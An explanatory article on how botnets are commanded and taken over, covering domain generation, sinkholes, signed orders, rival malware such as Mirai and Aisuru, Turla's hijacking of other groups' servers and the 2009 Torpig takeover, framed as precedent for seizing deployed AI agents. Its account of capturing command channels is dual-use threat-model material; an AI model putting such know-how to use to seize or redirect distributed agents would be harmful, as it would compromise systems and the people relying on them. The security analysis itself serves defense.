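# Botnet takeovers and sinkholing as precedents for seizing distributed software agents

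## How a botnet is controlled and what it means to take one over

A botnet is a large set of machines that run the same hidden program under one operator's orders. The word "bot" can mean either the program or a machine that runs it. Most owners don't know their machines are infected. The operator uses the machines to send spam, steal passwords and card numbers, or flood a website with traffic until it fails. Some botnets have a few thousand machines, and others have more than a million.

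Because the operator controls all the machines remotely, an outsider can sometimes take control of them. Researchers, police forces, spies and rival criminals have repeatedly taken over whole botnets or parts of them since 2001. These takeovers are also precedents for considering whether someone could seize large numbers of deployed AI agents, which likewise run in many places and receive instructions and updates over a network. What the outsider gains depends on a few design choices in the malware, which are easiest to see by following one bot from infection to its first order.

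### From infection to the first order

*Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes a typical infection in a study of Torpig, a program that stole bank credentials. Criminals alter a legitimate but poorly secured website so that a visitor's browser fetches hostile code. The code tries to exploit flaws in the browser, and if one attempt works, the browser downloads and runs an installer. The new bot may have no harmful function yet. *How to Steal a Botnet and What Can Happen When You Do* (Kemmerer, 2013) describes bots as modular, meaning the operator adds whatever function a job requires. The bot therefore has to reach its operator before it is of much use.

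Leder, Werner and Martini (2009), in *Proactive Botnet Countermeasures*, separate botnet control into two layers. The addressing layer directs a bot to a machine that issues orders, and the command layer is the protocol used to send those orders. An outsider may capture the addressing layer but still fail to capture the command layer, a gap that is central to much of the later history.

The simplest way for bots to find their command server, the computer from which they fetch orders and updates, is through a fixed internet address in the malware. If the hosting company disconnects that server, the bots stop receiving orders. A domain name is more flexible because the operator can point it at a new server whenever the old one disappears. Some operators change the addresses behind a name every few minutes or hours, a technique known as fast flux, but the name itself remains a single point of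 failure.

A domain generation algorithm removes that weak point. Each bot independently computes the same list of domain names, usually from the date, and tries them in turn until a server gives a reply that fits the botnet's protocol. If a registrar suspends one name, the bots move on to the next. According to Stone-Gross and colleagues, to keep such a botnet the operator must control at least one name on the list and prevent anyone else from controlling a name that the bots will try earlier. The second is hard to guarantee, because anyone who extracts the algorithm from a copy of the malware can compute next month's names too. Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues did this on a large scale in *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware* (2016). They analyzed 43 malware families and variants, rebuilt the algorithms, and checked the registration status of more than 18 million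 generated names.

Other botnets have no central server. The U.S. Department of Justice's September 2026 announcement about the Sality botnet, *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, defines a peer-to-peer botnet as a decentralized network of bots that share commands directly. Each bot keeps a list of some other bots' addresses, called a peer list, and contacts them at intervals. According to *Command & Control* (2014), the operator uploads an order to one or a few bots anywhere in the network, and the bots pass it along until all have it. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) describes a hybrid design in which some bots listen for incoming connections and act as servers, while the rest block them and act only as clients. The same paper notes that a central server makes it easier for the operator to monitor the botnet's status and spread.

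### Domain names and sinkholes

Registering a domain name involves several parties, and a takeover could work through any of them. The person who wants the name (the registrant) pays a yearly fee to a registrar. The registry, which runs the master list for an ending such as .com, then records the name and the name servers responsible for it. Those name servers translate the name into an internet address. Whoever controls the registry's entry therefore decides which server the bots connect to, whatever the operator has done with their server.

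*Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* (2012), written for people who draft court orders, distinguishes "seize and take down" from "seize and operate". To take a name down, the registry makes it stop resolving, and the bots get an error. To let the authorities operate it, the registry redirects it to a server they choose. The *Framework for Registry Operator to Respond to Security Threats* (2017), from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, adds options for generated names that nobody has registered yet. A registry can block these names, or create them itself and hand them to defenders.

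A server that receives such redirected bots is called a sinkhole. Shadowserver's *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022), slides by a foundation that passes infection data to network owners, define sinkholing as taking over a resource that criminals use to control malware and redirecting it to a "benign listener". The resource is usually a domain name. The sinkhole logs the time of each contact, the infected machine's internet address and port, its network, country and city, and the name of the malware, which is enough for an internet provider to trace the customer. The sinkhole must often also reply in the protocol the bot expects, because a bot with a list of further domain names will try the next one if the reply does not fit.

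An outsider trying to register every domain name a botnet might use also has to spend far more than its operator. Stone-Gross and colleagues put the price of a .com or .net name at about $5 to $10 a year in 2009. If an algorithm generates 1,000 names a day, the outsider would need 365,000 names a year, which would cost $1.8 million to $3.7 million, whereas the operator needs only one working name at a time. The operator can also raise the number to 10,000 a day with a small change to the code. The cooperation of registries, which can block names in bulk, therefore matters more than a defender's budget.

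### How a bot checks an order

Once connected, the bot receives a message that may or may not come from the operator. The simplest malware doesn't check who sent it and executes any command in the right format.

Many operators encrypt their messages, but this often doesn't stop outsiders from sending false orders. Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so every bot must contain that key. An outsider who obtains one copy of the malware can extract the key and write messages that every other bot with the same key will accept. Hiding the key better only delays this because, as Leder and colleagues point out, the malware has to include everything a new bot needs to join the network, so an outsider can always build a clone. *SoK*, a survey of peer-to-peer botnets by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), examined twelve variants and found that all but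 one encrypted their traffic. In every case, reverse engineering, which reconstructs a program's logic from its compiled code, could recover the keys and algorithms.

A digital signature divides the job between two keys. The operator keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and puts only the matching public key into the bots, which can check signatures but cannot make them. In RSA, the scheme that signing botnets in the survey used, the public key consists of a number n, the product of two primes, and an exponent e. The private key is another exponent, d. To sign an order the operator boils it down to a number h, its hash, and computes

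s = h^d mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The bot computes s^e mod n and compares the result with its own hash of the order.

An example with small numbers shows the asymmetry. Let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and let the order's hash be 5. The signature is 14, the remainder when 5^7 = 78,125 is divided by 33. The bot computes 14^3 = 2,744, divides by 33, gets a remainder of 5, and accepts the order. Somebody who dissects the bot finds 33 and 3, but to forge a signature for a new order they also need the 7, and to work that out they must factor 33 into 3 × 11. This is easy for 33, but nobody is known to have done it for a 2,048-bit n, which has about 617 digits. Examining every bot would therefore not reveal the private key.

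All the peer-to-peer botnets that Rossow and colleagues found active in November 2012 signed their orders. A signature prevents outsiders from writing new orders, but it does not stop them from redirecting a bot or reading what it sends. In three of the signing variants surveyed, outsiders could also record a genuine order and replay it, because the orders carried no one-time number.

An update is an order to fetch a file and run it. It is the most valuable order because the file can contain new server addresses, a new domain algorithm or a new public key. An operator who keeps even one update route open can use it to undo a takeover. Someone taking over a botnet can also use updates if the bots accept their orders. Leder and colleagues note that some bots have a built-in uninstall command, and that where it is missing, whoever is taking over could send an "update" that removes the malware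 or replaces it with something harmless.

### Four grades of capture

In a takeover limited to observation, the taker receives what the bots send. To do this, the taker must get the bots to contact a machine it controls, for example by redirecting a domain name or getting onto their peer lists, and must know the protocol well enough to read the traffic. Neither requires the operator's private key. In a peer-to-peer botnet, a fake bot may be enough, and the operator may never notice it.

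Isolation means that the operator can no longer reach the bots, so the taker has to close every route, including backups. Rossow and colleagues treat backups as a separate step, in which the taker either disables the backup channel or keeps the bots from switching to it. Bots can be isolated without being observed. When a registry removes a domain name, for example, the bots are cut off and nobody receives their messages. The equivalent for peer-to-peer botnets is partitioning, in which the taker destroys the links between bots until orders no longer spread. Rossow and colleagues regard partitioning as a last resort because it is nearly impossible to reverse and leaves no log of victims, although they concede that sinkholes are conspicuous and that operators may attack them.

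Command is the grade of takeover at which the bots carry out the taker's orders. If the bots don't authenticate commands, the taker only needs to know the protocol and any shared key. If commands must be signed, the taker needs the private key or a flaw in the signature check. A taker can have command without isolation, in which case the bots also carry out the original operator's orders.

Removal means eliminating the malware on the infected machine. Someone who has taken command of the botnet can order this if the bots have an uninstall or update function. Otherwise, someone has to reach the machines another way. Removal also raises a problem of permission. Leder and colleagues observe that running software on a stranger's computer is illegal in most countries, and a faulty removal tool could disable, say, a medical device.

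Dittrich (2012), in *So You Want to Take Over a Botnet*, ranks responses on a finer scale of aggressiveness: passive observation, infiltration, manipulation, takeover, takedown and eradication. More aggressive responses are not always harder. Takedown ranks above takeover, but when a botnet uses signed orders and a single domain name, cutting off the operator is far easier than giving the bots an order.

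### What the taker gets hold of

Taking over a botnet's control channel means seizing the domain names, addresses or peer-list entries that the operator and bots use to find each other. Whoever seizes them can then listen to the bots' traffic and perhaps cut the bots off from the operator, but bots that require signed commands will still reject any that lack the operator's signature.

Seizing the operator's servers or keys is a different operation, usually carried out by the police. Leder and colleagues give three conditions for shutting down a botnet at its server: the botnet is centralized, somebody has located the server, and the hosting provider cooperates. Some providers make money by refusing to cooperate. A seized server may contain records of the victims, and if the private key is on its disk, whoever seized it can also command the botnet.

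An outsider may also act on the infected machine itself by exploiting a bug in the bot, or the owner may run antivirus software. Requiring signed commands doesn't prevent this, because neither method depends on the bot accepting a command. But each machine has to be accessed separately, and code that exploits a bug can crash the computer.

### One botnet of 1,000 bots, built three ways

Three hypothetical botnets each have 1,000 bots. In the first, the bots contact one domain name for orders every hour, and the only check is a shared symmetric key. The second is identical except that the operator signs each order. In the third, the bots pass signed orders to one another and have no server. None has a backup channel or exploitable bugs in its software. The table shows how far an outsider without the private key can get through each botnet's own channel.

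| Grade | Unauthenticated server | Server with signed orders | Peer-to-peer with signed orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Yes | Yes | Yes, but coverage may be partial |
| Isolation | Yes | Yes, while the outsider holds the name | Possible, if the outsider rewrites the peer lists |
| Command | Yes | No | No |
| Removal | Yes, by uninstall or update order | No | No |

To take over a botnet of the first design, the outsider analyzes one copy of the malware to learn the domain name and the key, then persuades the registry to redirect the name to a sinkhole. Within an hour, every bot that is switched on has contacted the sinkhole, and the operator has lost contact with the botnet. The outsider can then use the sinkhole's next reply to instruct all 1,000 bots to download a removal tool.

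The first steps of taking over the second design are just as quick. But when the outsider sends the removal order, 1,000 bots check the signature and discard it, so the malware stays installed. The outsider must keep control of the name and keep the sinkhole running for as long as infected machines remain, because an operator who recovers the name still has the private key and can resume at once. If police seize the server instead, the result depends on where the operator signs orders. If the key is on the server's disk, police gain all four grades of control. If the operator signs orders on a laptop before uploading them, the disk holds only old orders, which are useful only if the bots accept replays.

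In a hypothetical botnet of the third design, 250 bots accept incoming connections and 750 sit behind home routers or firewalls that block them. This proportion is realistic, since Rossow and colleagues found that 60 to 87% of listed peers were blocked in this way. Each bot's peer list holds 20 entries, which makes 20,000 in all. An outsider who requests peer lists from one bot after another gets answers from at most 250. A fake bot that gets into many peer lists can reach more, because the other 750 will contact it themselves.

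To isolate the bots, the outsider must replace the working entries among those 20,000 with sinkholes faster than the bots repair their lists. If the outsider misses 50 of the reachable bots, the operator can give one of them a signed order with fresh peer addresses, and the order will spread to the rest of the 50 and to any bot that still lists one of them. When Rossow and colleagues cut off single bots in live botnets, the reachable ones recovered quickly because other bots still had their addresses. Bots behind routers could stay cut off indefinitely unless a backup channel reconnected them.

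## Malware that takes machines and networks from other malware, 2001 to 2026

The outsiders in those examples work through the botnet's own channel, but competing malware usually breaks into the infected machine, deletes or stops the program already there and keeps the machine. This is displacement, and signed orders do not prevent it. A few groups have instead taken over a rival's servers or domain names and gained control of many machines at once.

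### Worms that removed worms

Code Red, a worm that spread in the summer of 2001, copied itself from machine to machine without the owners' help, through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. CERT/CC (2001), a U.S. center that coordinates responses to such flaws, cited reports that two variants might already have affected more than 250,000 machines. On September 1, the code of a second worm, Code Green, appeared on a security mailing list. It was designed to fix machines that Code Red still infected. According to LinuxSecurity's *Automatic patching*, Code Green's author, Herbert HexXer, left readers to assemble and run the code themselves and refused responsibility for any damage. Markus Kern wrote a similar worm, CRclean, but deliberately broke the public version of its code.

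Neither worm is known to have spread far, but administrators took the possibility seriously. When a wave of probes hit web servers on September 18, a subscriber to another mailing list asked whether it was Code Green. Howard (2001), in *Code Green???*, replied that the probes were using a backdoor (a hidden way in) left by the Code Red II worm, and that his network was seeing more than 20 hits a second. The probes came from Nimda, a hostile worm. Helpful worms scan and break in just as hostile ones do, so administrators can't easily tell them apart from the logs.

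In 2003 somebody actually released a counter-worm. Blaster had been spreading for a week through a flaw in Windows when Welchia began to enter machines through the same flaw. Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* cites the security firm Symantec as saying that Welchia deleted Blaster's file, then tried to download Microsoft's patch from the Windows Update site, install it and restart the machine. Smarter MSP, a trade blog, adds that the worm would delete itself on January 1, 2004. This repair went further than cutting off a command server, since it removed the malware and closed the flaw.

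Welchia did its damage by the way it searched for new machines. It sent a ping, a short message that checks whether a machine is there, to one address after another, and each machine it had repaired joined the search. Symantec said this traffic was swamping company networks and keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Rowe (2003), in *Urgent*, reported that the pings had "effectively stopped all traffic" at Oakland University, although a recent power cut had added to the trouble. Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand, according to Smarter MSP.

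The U.S. Navy was vulnerable to Welchia because it was still testing a patch that Microsoft had released a month earlier. One of its captains described this as "erring on the side of caution" in Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The worm got in during the week the Navy had planned to install the patch and brought web services on 50,000 PCs to a near standstill. Smarter MSP writes that the worm shut down the Navy's unclassified network, but IT World Canada carried the Navy's own statement that the network never went offline. The Navy had held the patch back to learn what it might break, whereas Welchia's author installed it on strangers' machines without their consent and broke the networks around them.

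### Netsky, Bagle and "Kill Zeus"

In early 2004, malware writers began using their malware to remove rivals' malware. The email worm Mydoom installed a program that accepted files from outside and ran them. According to *Year 2004*, a history by the antivirus company Kaspersky, another worm, Doomjuice, spread by sending itself to that program, so it could infect Mydoom's victims without a new break-in. Netsky, which appeared in mid-February, deleted Mydoom from the machines it infected, and later versions also deleted the worm Bagle.

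The other authors answered with new versions. The Register (2004) counted nine of Bagle and three of Netsky between February 27 and March 3, and reported a version of Mydoom that Netsky could not disable. Kaspersky dates five new variants to a three-hour period on March 3. The authors also left messages for each other in their code. One message, in a version of Bagle, asked Netsky's author not to "ruin our business", according to Silicon Republic's *It's war as worm writers trade secret insults in code*.

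Bagle later gained a less obvious defense against Netsky. Many programs set a named marker in memory when they start, so that a second copy will find it and quit. *The Beagle Worm History & Lessons 2* describes how Bagle set Netsky's marker. Any copy of Netsky that started afterwards shut itself down before it could remove Bagle.

Sven Jaschan, a German teenager, wrote Netsky. After his arrest in May 2004, he admitted to writing more than two dozen Netsky viruses and another worm, Sasser, the journalist Bernhard Warner reported. He had originally wanted to write a "good" worm that would hunt down Mydoom and Bagle, according to DW's *Germany's World Class Computer Worms*. PC owners gained little from this, because a PC that Netsky had cleaned now had Netsky, and Kaspersky attributes 80 to 90% of malicious traffic in March and April 2004 to the most prolific versions of the rival worms. The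 feud also substantially increased the output of both the Netsky and the Bagle gangs, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2010), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site.

By 2010 criminals could buy malware that removed a competitor's malware. Zeus was then the dominant kit for building botnets that steal banking passwords. A new competitor, SpyEye, cost $500, according to Softpedia's *New Crimeware Toolkit Threatens Zeus*. SonicWall notes that from version 1.0.7 SpyEye could remove Zeus from a victim's machine. The buyer turned this on with an option called "Kill Zeus". Removing Zeus gave SpyEye exclusive access to the victim's usernames and passwords, as ITBusiness.ca explained. Exclusive access matters more in bank theft than in spam, because two thieves with the same password are competing for the same money.

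SpyEye could also profit from a Zeus infection without removing it, by copying stolen data as Zeus sent it to its command server, according to Infopackets' *New Spy Eye 'Toolkit' Kills Trojan, Then Steals Bank Info*. The contest ended in a merger of the two kits. KrebsOnSecurity's *Revisiting the SpyEye/ZeuS Merger* (2011) reports that in October 2010 their authors were stopping work on Zeus and planning the merger, and that test versions of the hybrid were circulating a few months later.

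### Mirai and the reboot

Mirai spread the competition between malware to routers, cameras and video recorders in August 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs its growth from more than 1,000 samples of the malware and from scans that reached a monitored block of 4.7 million internet addresses. Each bot contacted random addresses and, when a device offered remote login, tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, mostly factory defaults. If a pair worked, the bot reported the device to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The botnet infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, settled at 200,000 to 300,000 and briefly reached 600,000 in late November.

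Once installed, Mirai killed the device's remote login service and any other malware it recognized, including other versions of Mirai. Sinanovic and Mrdovic (2017) describe how it then occupied the ports, the device's numbered connection points, so that the login service could not restart. It kept searching memory for rivals that had got in some other way. Antonakakis and colleagues trace these functions to the botnet's first two months, and found the aggressive killing of competitors in a sample from September 29, 2016.

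Mirai kept rivals off a device's ports only until the device restarted. To hide itself, Mirai deleted its own file and ran only in memory, so a restart erased it. The device came back with its login service open and its factory password unchanged. An owner who restarted a slow router therefore removed Mirai but left the router open to the next botnet that scanned its address.

More botnets joined that contest after Mirai's source code became public on September 30. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 clusters of control servers that shared no infrastructure, though they could not tie each one to a separate operator. The original botnet had the most lookups at one large American internet provider until early October, when two newer ones overtook it. Improvements to the software don't explain which botnets grew largest. The cluster with the most lookups showed no development in its samples,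 while another that kept adding passwords ranked 19th. Some operators used their botnets to attack each other's servers, and 47 of the 484 control server addresses in the study were targets of Mirai attacks.

The November peak came from a new variant that exploited a flaw in the way internet providers remotely manage home routers. The variant caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. Antonakakis and colleagues think the company's ability to update its customers' routers automatically best explains the fall in infections that followed. The update fixed the flaw, so restarting a router did not make it vulnerable again.

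Two other programs competed for Mirai's devices without selling attacks. Rapidity Networks discovered Hajime in October 2016. It spread through default passwords, as Mirai did, but it was a peer-to-peer botnet and had no attack function. Symantec reported in April 2017 that Hajime blocked four ports used by other malware and displayed a signed message in which its author claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 Hajime devices that month. The protection was lost whenever a device restarted, as Mirai's was, and owners had only the author's word that the next update wouldn't add an attack function.

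BrickerBot ended the competition for a device by destroying it. The security firm Radware discovered it in March 2017, when a decoy device recorded 1,895 attempted attacks in four days. BrickerBot logged in with default passwords, corrupted the device's storage and cut its network connection. Some devices then needed new firmware, and others had to be replaced. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, said he did this to deny botnets the devices that nobody would secure. When he announced his retirement in December 2017, he claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices, but nobody has confirmed the number.

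### Aisuru, Kimwolf and Rapper Bot's lost devices

Mirai's descendants still compete for the same kinds of device. The largest in 2025 was Aisuru, which had about 300,000 bots according to *The Most Powerful Ever?*, a September 2025 analysis by the Chinese security laboratory XLab. Much of Aisuru's growth came from a break-in in April 2025, when a member of the group broke into the server that the router maker Totolink used to distribute updates and made it deliver a malicious script. Routers that requested an update could then be infected, and the botnet soon passed 100,000 devices. XLab heard this account from an anonymous source and supported it with traffic data showing that the domain serving the malware reached about 673,000th place in a worldwide popularity ranking within a month of its creation. The hole in the update server has since been closed, but the botnet stayed at about 300,000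 bots.

Aisuru's operators fought the operators of another botnet, Rapper Bot, over one type of video recorder. By then, killing routines checked for behavior typical of malware, such as a program deleting its own file after starting, which Mirai had done to hide. Aisuru therefore kept its file under an innocuous-looking name and gave its running process the name of an ordinary system program. In spring 2025, Aisuru's enemies posted a screenshot of its control panel and tagged Totolink and Interpol. XLab interpreted this as an attempt to bring in the police.

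On August 6, 2025, federal agents arrested Ethan Foltz of Oregon on suspicion of running Rapper Bot, which KrebsOnSecurity (2025) described as a network of tens of thousands of hacked devices. The authorities also seized its control servers, which isolated the bots but didn't fix the flaws that Rapper Bot had used to infect them.

Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout, told KrebsOnSecurity in October 2025 that the remaining botnets had "pieced out" Rapper Bot's devices. He said another botnet generally takes over even a restarted and cleaned device within minutes of its going back online. TechSpot's *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*, which is based on a Wall Street Journal report, likewise reports that Rapper Bot's takedown left tens of thousands of machines open to rivals. According to the Journal, there were up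 to 95,000 such machines, and Aisuru took more than a quarter of them.

These accounts agree and draw on engineers whose companies see the attack traffic, so Aisuru very probably did absorb devices from Rapper Bot. How much this mattered to Aisuru is less certain. A quarter of 95,000 is about 24,000 devices, or 8% of what Aisuru already had, and the published estimates of its size are the same for April and September. At least by number of devices, the record attacks of that autumn depended mostly on machines that Rapper Bot had not held when the police acted.

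Aisuru's operators then found a much larger pool of devices to take over. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes Aisuru and Kimwolf as two codebases run by the same operators, with Kimwolf written for Android devices. Kimwolf had taken over more than two million Android TV boxes by January 2026, according to CyberScoop. It reached them through residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through devices in other people's homes. Many cheap TV boxes come with proxy software already installed. They also accept commands from any device on the same home network without a password, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) explained. Kimwolf's operators sent traffic through the proxy service into the home network and took over the box from there, so they never had to seize the proxy company's servers.

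The same approach worked on other proxy networks. In July 2026, the FBI and Google disrupted NetNut, a proxy network of more than two million devices. Google pointed to reports that attackers had used NetNut to infect devices with versions of Mirai. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) adds that the apps that enrolled these devices did not clearly notify the devices' owners.

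For five months, Nokia Deepfield and Comcast (2026) followed JackSkid, a botnet that competed with other malware for the TV boxes. Its installer removed six rival programs by name, as well as old versions of JackSkid. Another component monitored newly started programs and killed competitors within milliseconds.

On March 19, 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany announced the takedown of four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that by then several newer botnets had copied Kimwolf's method of infection and were competing for the same devices. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) notes that the day before the announcement, Nokia's researchers had described a new Mirai descendant that was removing rivals from tens of thousands of TV boxes.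 JackSkid's operator returned within days with a new version that carried a new list of competitors to kill. It had five working server addresses, down from at least 98.

### Taking over another group's channel

Malware displaces its rivals one machine at a time, but a group that captures a rival's domain names or servers can reach every infected machine that connects to them. The best-documented group to have done this is Turla, which the United States and its allies attribute to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB).

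Andromeda was criminal malware from the early 2010s that spread on USB sticks. Police dismantled its network in 2017, but old copies survived. In January 2023 the security firm Mandiant reported that a group it suspected to be Turla had registered at least three of Andromeda's expired command domains. Researchers had used the same method against Torpig and Conficker in 2009. In December 2021 someone at a Ukrainian organization had plugged in an infected USB stick, and the bot on it began to contact a domain that the group registered the following month.

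Turla first surveyed the infected machines that contacted its servers. In September 2022 it sent one of them a reconnaissance tool and then a backdoor, through which it collected documents. Mandiant found Andromeda making contact from several other machines but saw Turla's tools on only that one. A criminal operator would have used all of them, but most were useless for spying, and each extra installation would have raised the risk of discovery. Andromeda also provided cover, since an administrator who finds it has little reason to suspect an intelligence service.

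The security firm watchTowr used the same method openly in January 2025 on web shells, scripts that intruders leave on a hacked web server so that they can run commands on it through a browser. Some popular web shells contained a hidden callback that told their developers where each copy was running, so the developers could take over servers that other people had hacked. watchTowr registered more than 40 expired domains that had received these callbacks, for about $20 each. More than 4,000 live backdoors contacted them, some on government systems in Bangladesh, China and Nigeria. A less scrupulous buyer could have used the information to enter the servers, but watchTowr logged the requests, sent no commands and gave the domains to Shadowserver to run as sinkholes.

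Attackers can use expired domains to take over a network only if its owner has abandoned it. In October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the U.S. National Security Agency described how Turla had taken over infrastructure from an Iranian group that was still active. Turla had been using two Iranian spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus. Commanding them required their cryptographic keys. Turla had also broken into the Iranian group's own systems, where it obtained lists of active victims, login credentials and the code needed to build its own copies of Neuron. It looked for one Iranian backdoor on machines in at least 35 countries, and it used the Iranians' control servers to install its own tools on victims that interested it. The agencies judged that the Iranians almost certainly did not know Turla was using their tools.

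Turla went further with a group based in Pakistan. Microsoft and the network company Lumen reported in December 2024 that Turla had entered one of the group's command servers in December 2022 and eventually reached 33 of them. In Afghanistan, Turla used the servers to place its own backdoors on government networks, including those of the foreign ministry and the intelligence service. In India, it mostly left the victims alone and took data that the group had already stolen from military and defense organizations and stored on its servers. By 2023, Turla had also moved from the servers to the Pakistani operators' own workstations. These takeovers gave Turla intelligence as well as access, and any investigation of the break-ins would lead first to Pakistan.

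### No duty of care

Rival operators ignore the laws that limit what police may run on other people's computers, and they do not answer to the owners if their software fails. If the code that kills competing malware crashed one device in a hundred, a criminal who took over 95,000 devices would lose 950 and still have 94,050 bots. Police who did the same would have to explain the crashes to 950 owners, and could not have known beforehand which of them depended on their devices.

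Criminals who earn money from infected devices have a reason to keep them working. Aisuru's bots measure their upload speed, which XLab believes helps the operators pick good connections to sell as proxies, and they disable the Linux function that would shut them down when memory runs short. Worms whose authors had no such income did some of the worst damage. Welchia's author had no income to lose when the networks around the repaired machines stalled, and BrickerBot's author wanted to destroy the devices. But criminals care about a device only as long as it is useful as a bot. In October 2025, Krebs's sources reported that Aisuru's attacks were sending so much traffic out of American internet providers that other customers' service suffered.

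Rival malware's more lasting advantage is that it stays on the machine. Mirai held the ports for as long as it ran, and JackSkid continuously watched for new malware. When police seize a command server, the devices remain just as vulnerable as before, and the next scanner may arrive within minutes. To keep other malware out, police would have to run their own software on the devices indefinitely without the owners' agreement, or persuade whoever can update the devices to close the hole, as Deutsche Telekom did in 2016.

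## Torpig and Conficker, 2009: capture by registering domain names

Competing malware has to break into each machine it takes, but the owner of the right domain name only has to wait for the bots to make contact. In January 2009, a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over Torpig this way and held it for ten days. That winter, a much larger group of companies and researchers used domain names to keep the Conficker worm's operator from reaching it. The Santa Barbara team could have sent its bots orders but chose not to, while the Conficker group could not send orders at all, even though it controlled far more names.

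### How Torpig's bots found their server

Torpig depended on another program, Mebroot, which hid in the part of the disk that a computer reads first when it starts. Mebroot had no harmful function of its own, but every two hours it contacted its own server, which could install, update or remove modules. Torpig was a set of these modules. Mebroot inserted them into browsers, email programs and other applications, where they could read passwords before the browser encrypted them. Every 20 minutes Torpig sent what it had collected to a separate Torpig server. Stone-Gross and colleagues replaced only the Torpig server. The criminals kept tight control of Mebroot's domain names, and nobody had published a way to get around its encryption.

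A Torpig bot worked out its server's domain name from the date. It first computed a name that stayed the same all week and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz, in that order. If none gave a valid reply, it computed a second name, which changed every day, and tried the same endings. If those also failed, it tried a few fixed names in its configuration file.

The daily name had nine characters: four computed from the date, the fixed letters h and x, and a scrambled abbreviation of the month, such as "anj" for January. For January 25, 2009, the routine gives yhhsx6anj. Every bot with a correct clock computed the same name.

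Two flaws made the takeover possible. The operators usually registered the weekly .com name, and sometimes the .net name as a backup, but they did not register them all in advance, so an outsider could buy the name that every bot would try first in a future week. The bots also could not reliably tell who had written a reply. Torpig disguised its messages with a simple scheme that researchers had broken at the end of 2008, so any server that used the right format could pass as the operators' own.

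The operators could have avoided the first flaw for $260 to $520 a year. A bot that gets a valid reply from the weekly .com name does not try any other, so the operators needed to register only 52 names a year, at $5 to $10 each, before anyone else did.

### Ten days in control

The team bought the .com and .net names for three consecutive weeks, from January 25 to February 15. The criminals already held the .biz names. As a precaution, the team used two registrars and two hosting companies, and chose hosts known for ignoring abuse complaints, because a sinkhole that receives stolen passwords looks much like a criminal's server to an outsider. On January 31 the .com registrar suspended the name after a complaint. The bots switched to the team's .net name, so the collection continued while the team got the .com name back.

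The server began logging on January 19, and 359 infected machines contacted it immediately, six days early. Stone-Gross and colleagues concluded that these machines probably had their clocks set wrong. The others arrived on schedule, and more than three-quarters of all the bots the team observed appeared within the first 48 hours.

When a bot delivered stolen data, the server could reply with a short acknowledgement or a new configuration file. The team only ever sent the acknowledgement. The configuration file set how often the bot made contact and which backup servers it used. It also controlled Torpig's phishing, in which the bot waited for the victim to visit a bank's website and then inserted a fake form asking for card or social security numbers.

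The team's first principle was to run the sinkhole in a way that minimized harm to the victims and to the targets of attacks. Its second was to collect enough information to notify the people affected and help them repair the damage. To minimize harm, the server had to reply to the bots, because bots that got no valid reply would have gone to the .biz names and given their passwords to the criminals. The team also considered sending a blank configuration, which might have removed the banks from Torpig's list of targets, but decided against it because the change could have unforeseen effects on a critical computer, such as a hospital server. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover*, gave a similar reason for not sending a command to uninstall Torpig.

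Because of this caution, the bots kept the configuration the criminals had given them. They went on collecting passwords and could still show victims the fake forms. The stolen data went to the researchers for ten days and then to criminals again. Testing a blank configuration on the team's own computers would not have ruled out harm, however, because the victims' machines ran whatever software their owners had installed.

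The takeover ended on February 4, when Mebroot's operators sent out a new version of Torpig with a different domain algorithm. The bots began to compute names that the team did not own, so the names it had bought for the remaining 11 days became useless. The team had observed the whole botnet and could have commanded it, but had never cut the bots off from Mebroot's server, which every infected machine still contacted every two hours. Stone-Gross and colleagues could not explain why the operators waited ten days to send an update through that server.

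Several months later the operators also made the server's replies harder to forge by switching Torpig to Mebroot's protocol, which used stronger encryption. Stone-Gross and colleagues could not tell whether this was a response to their work or a routine update. In November 2009 about 50,000 infected machines were online at the same time, roughly as many as during the takeover.

### What the bots sent

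The team collected about 70 GB of data, including login details for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. PayPal had the most accounts (1,770), followed by the Italian postal bank Poste Italiane (765). The data also included 1,660 credit and debit card numbers. Thirty of these came from one computer, whose owner worked from home for a call center and typed in customers' card numbers.

Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated from published black-market prices that ten days of this data would have been worth between $83,000 and $8.3 million to the criminals. The range is wide because a stolen bank account could sell for $10 to $1,000. Even the low estimate is about 160 times what it would have cost to register a .com name for each week of a year.

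The data also showed that a single infection could expose several accounts. Nearly 38% of the stolen financial logins came from the browser's password manager, so Torpig could take them without waiting for the victim to log in. About 28% of victims whose passwords the team recorded had used the same username and password on more than one site. If a bank reset the password of one of these customers, it would have secured only one of the accounts at risk.

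Notifying the victims took a lot of work. The team had to find a contact at each of the 410 institutions, 310 of which had ten or fewer stolen accounts. It worked with internet providers, the FBI and the U.S. Department of Defense, and this cooperation led to the suspension of the domain names the criminals were then using for Torpig. Registrars were also difficult to reach, and in one case it took several days to find the right person.

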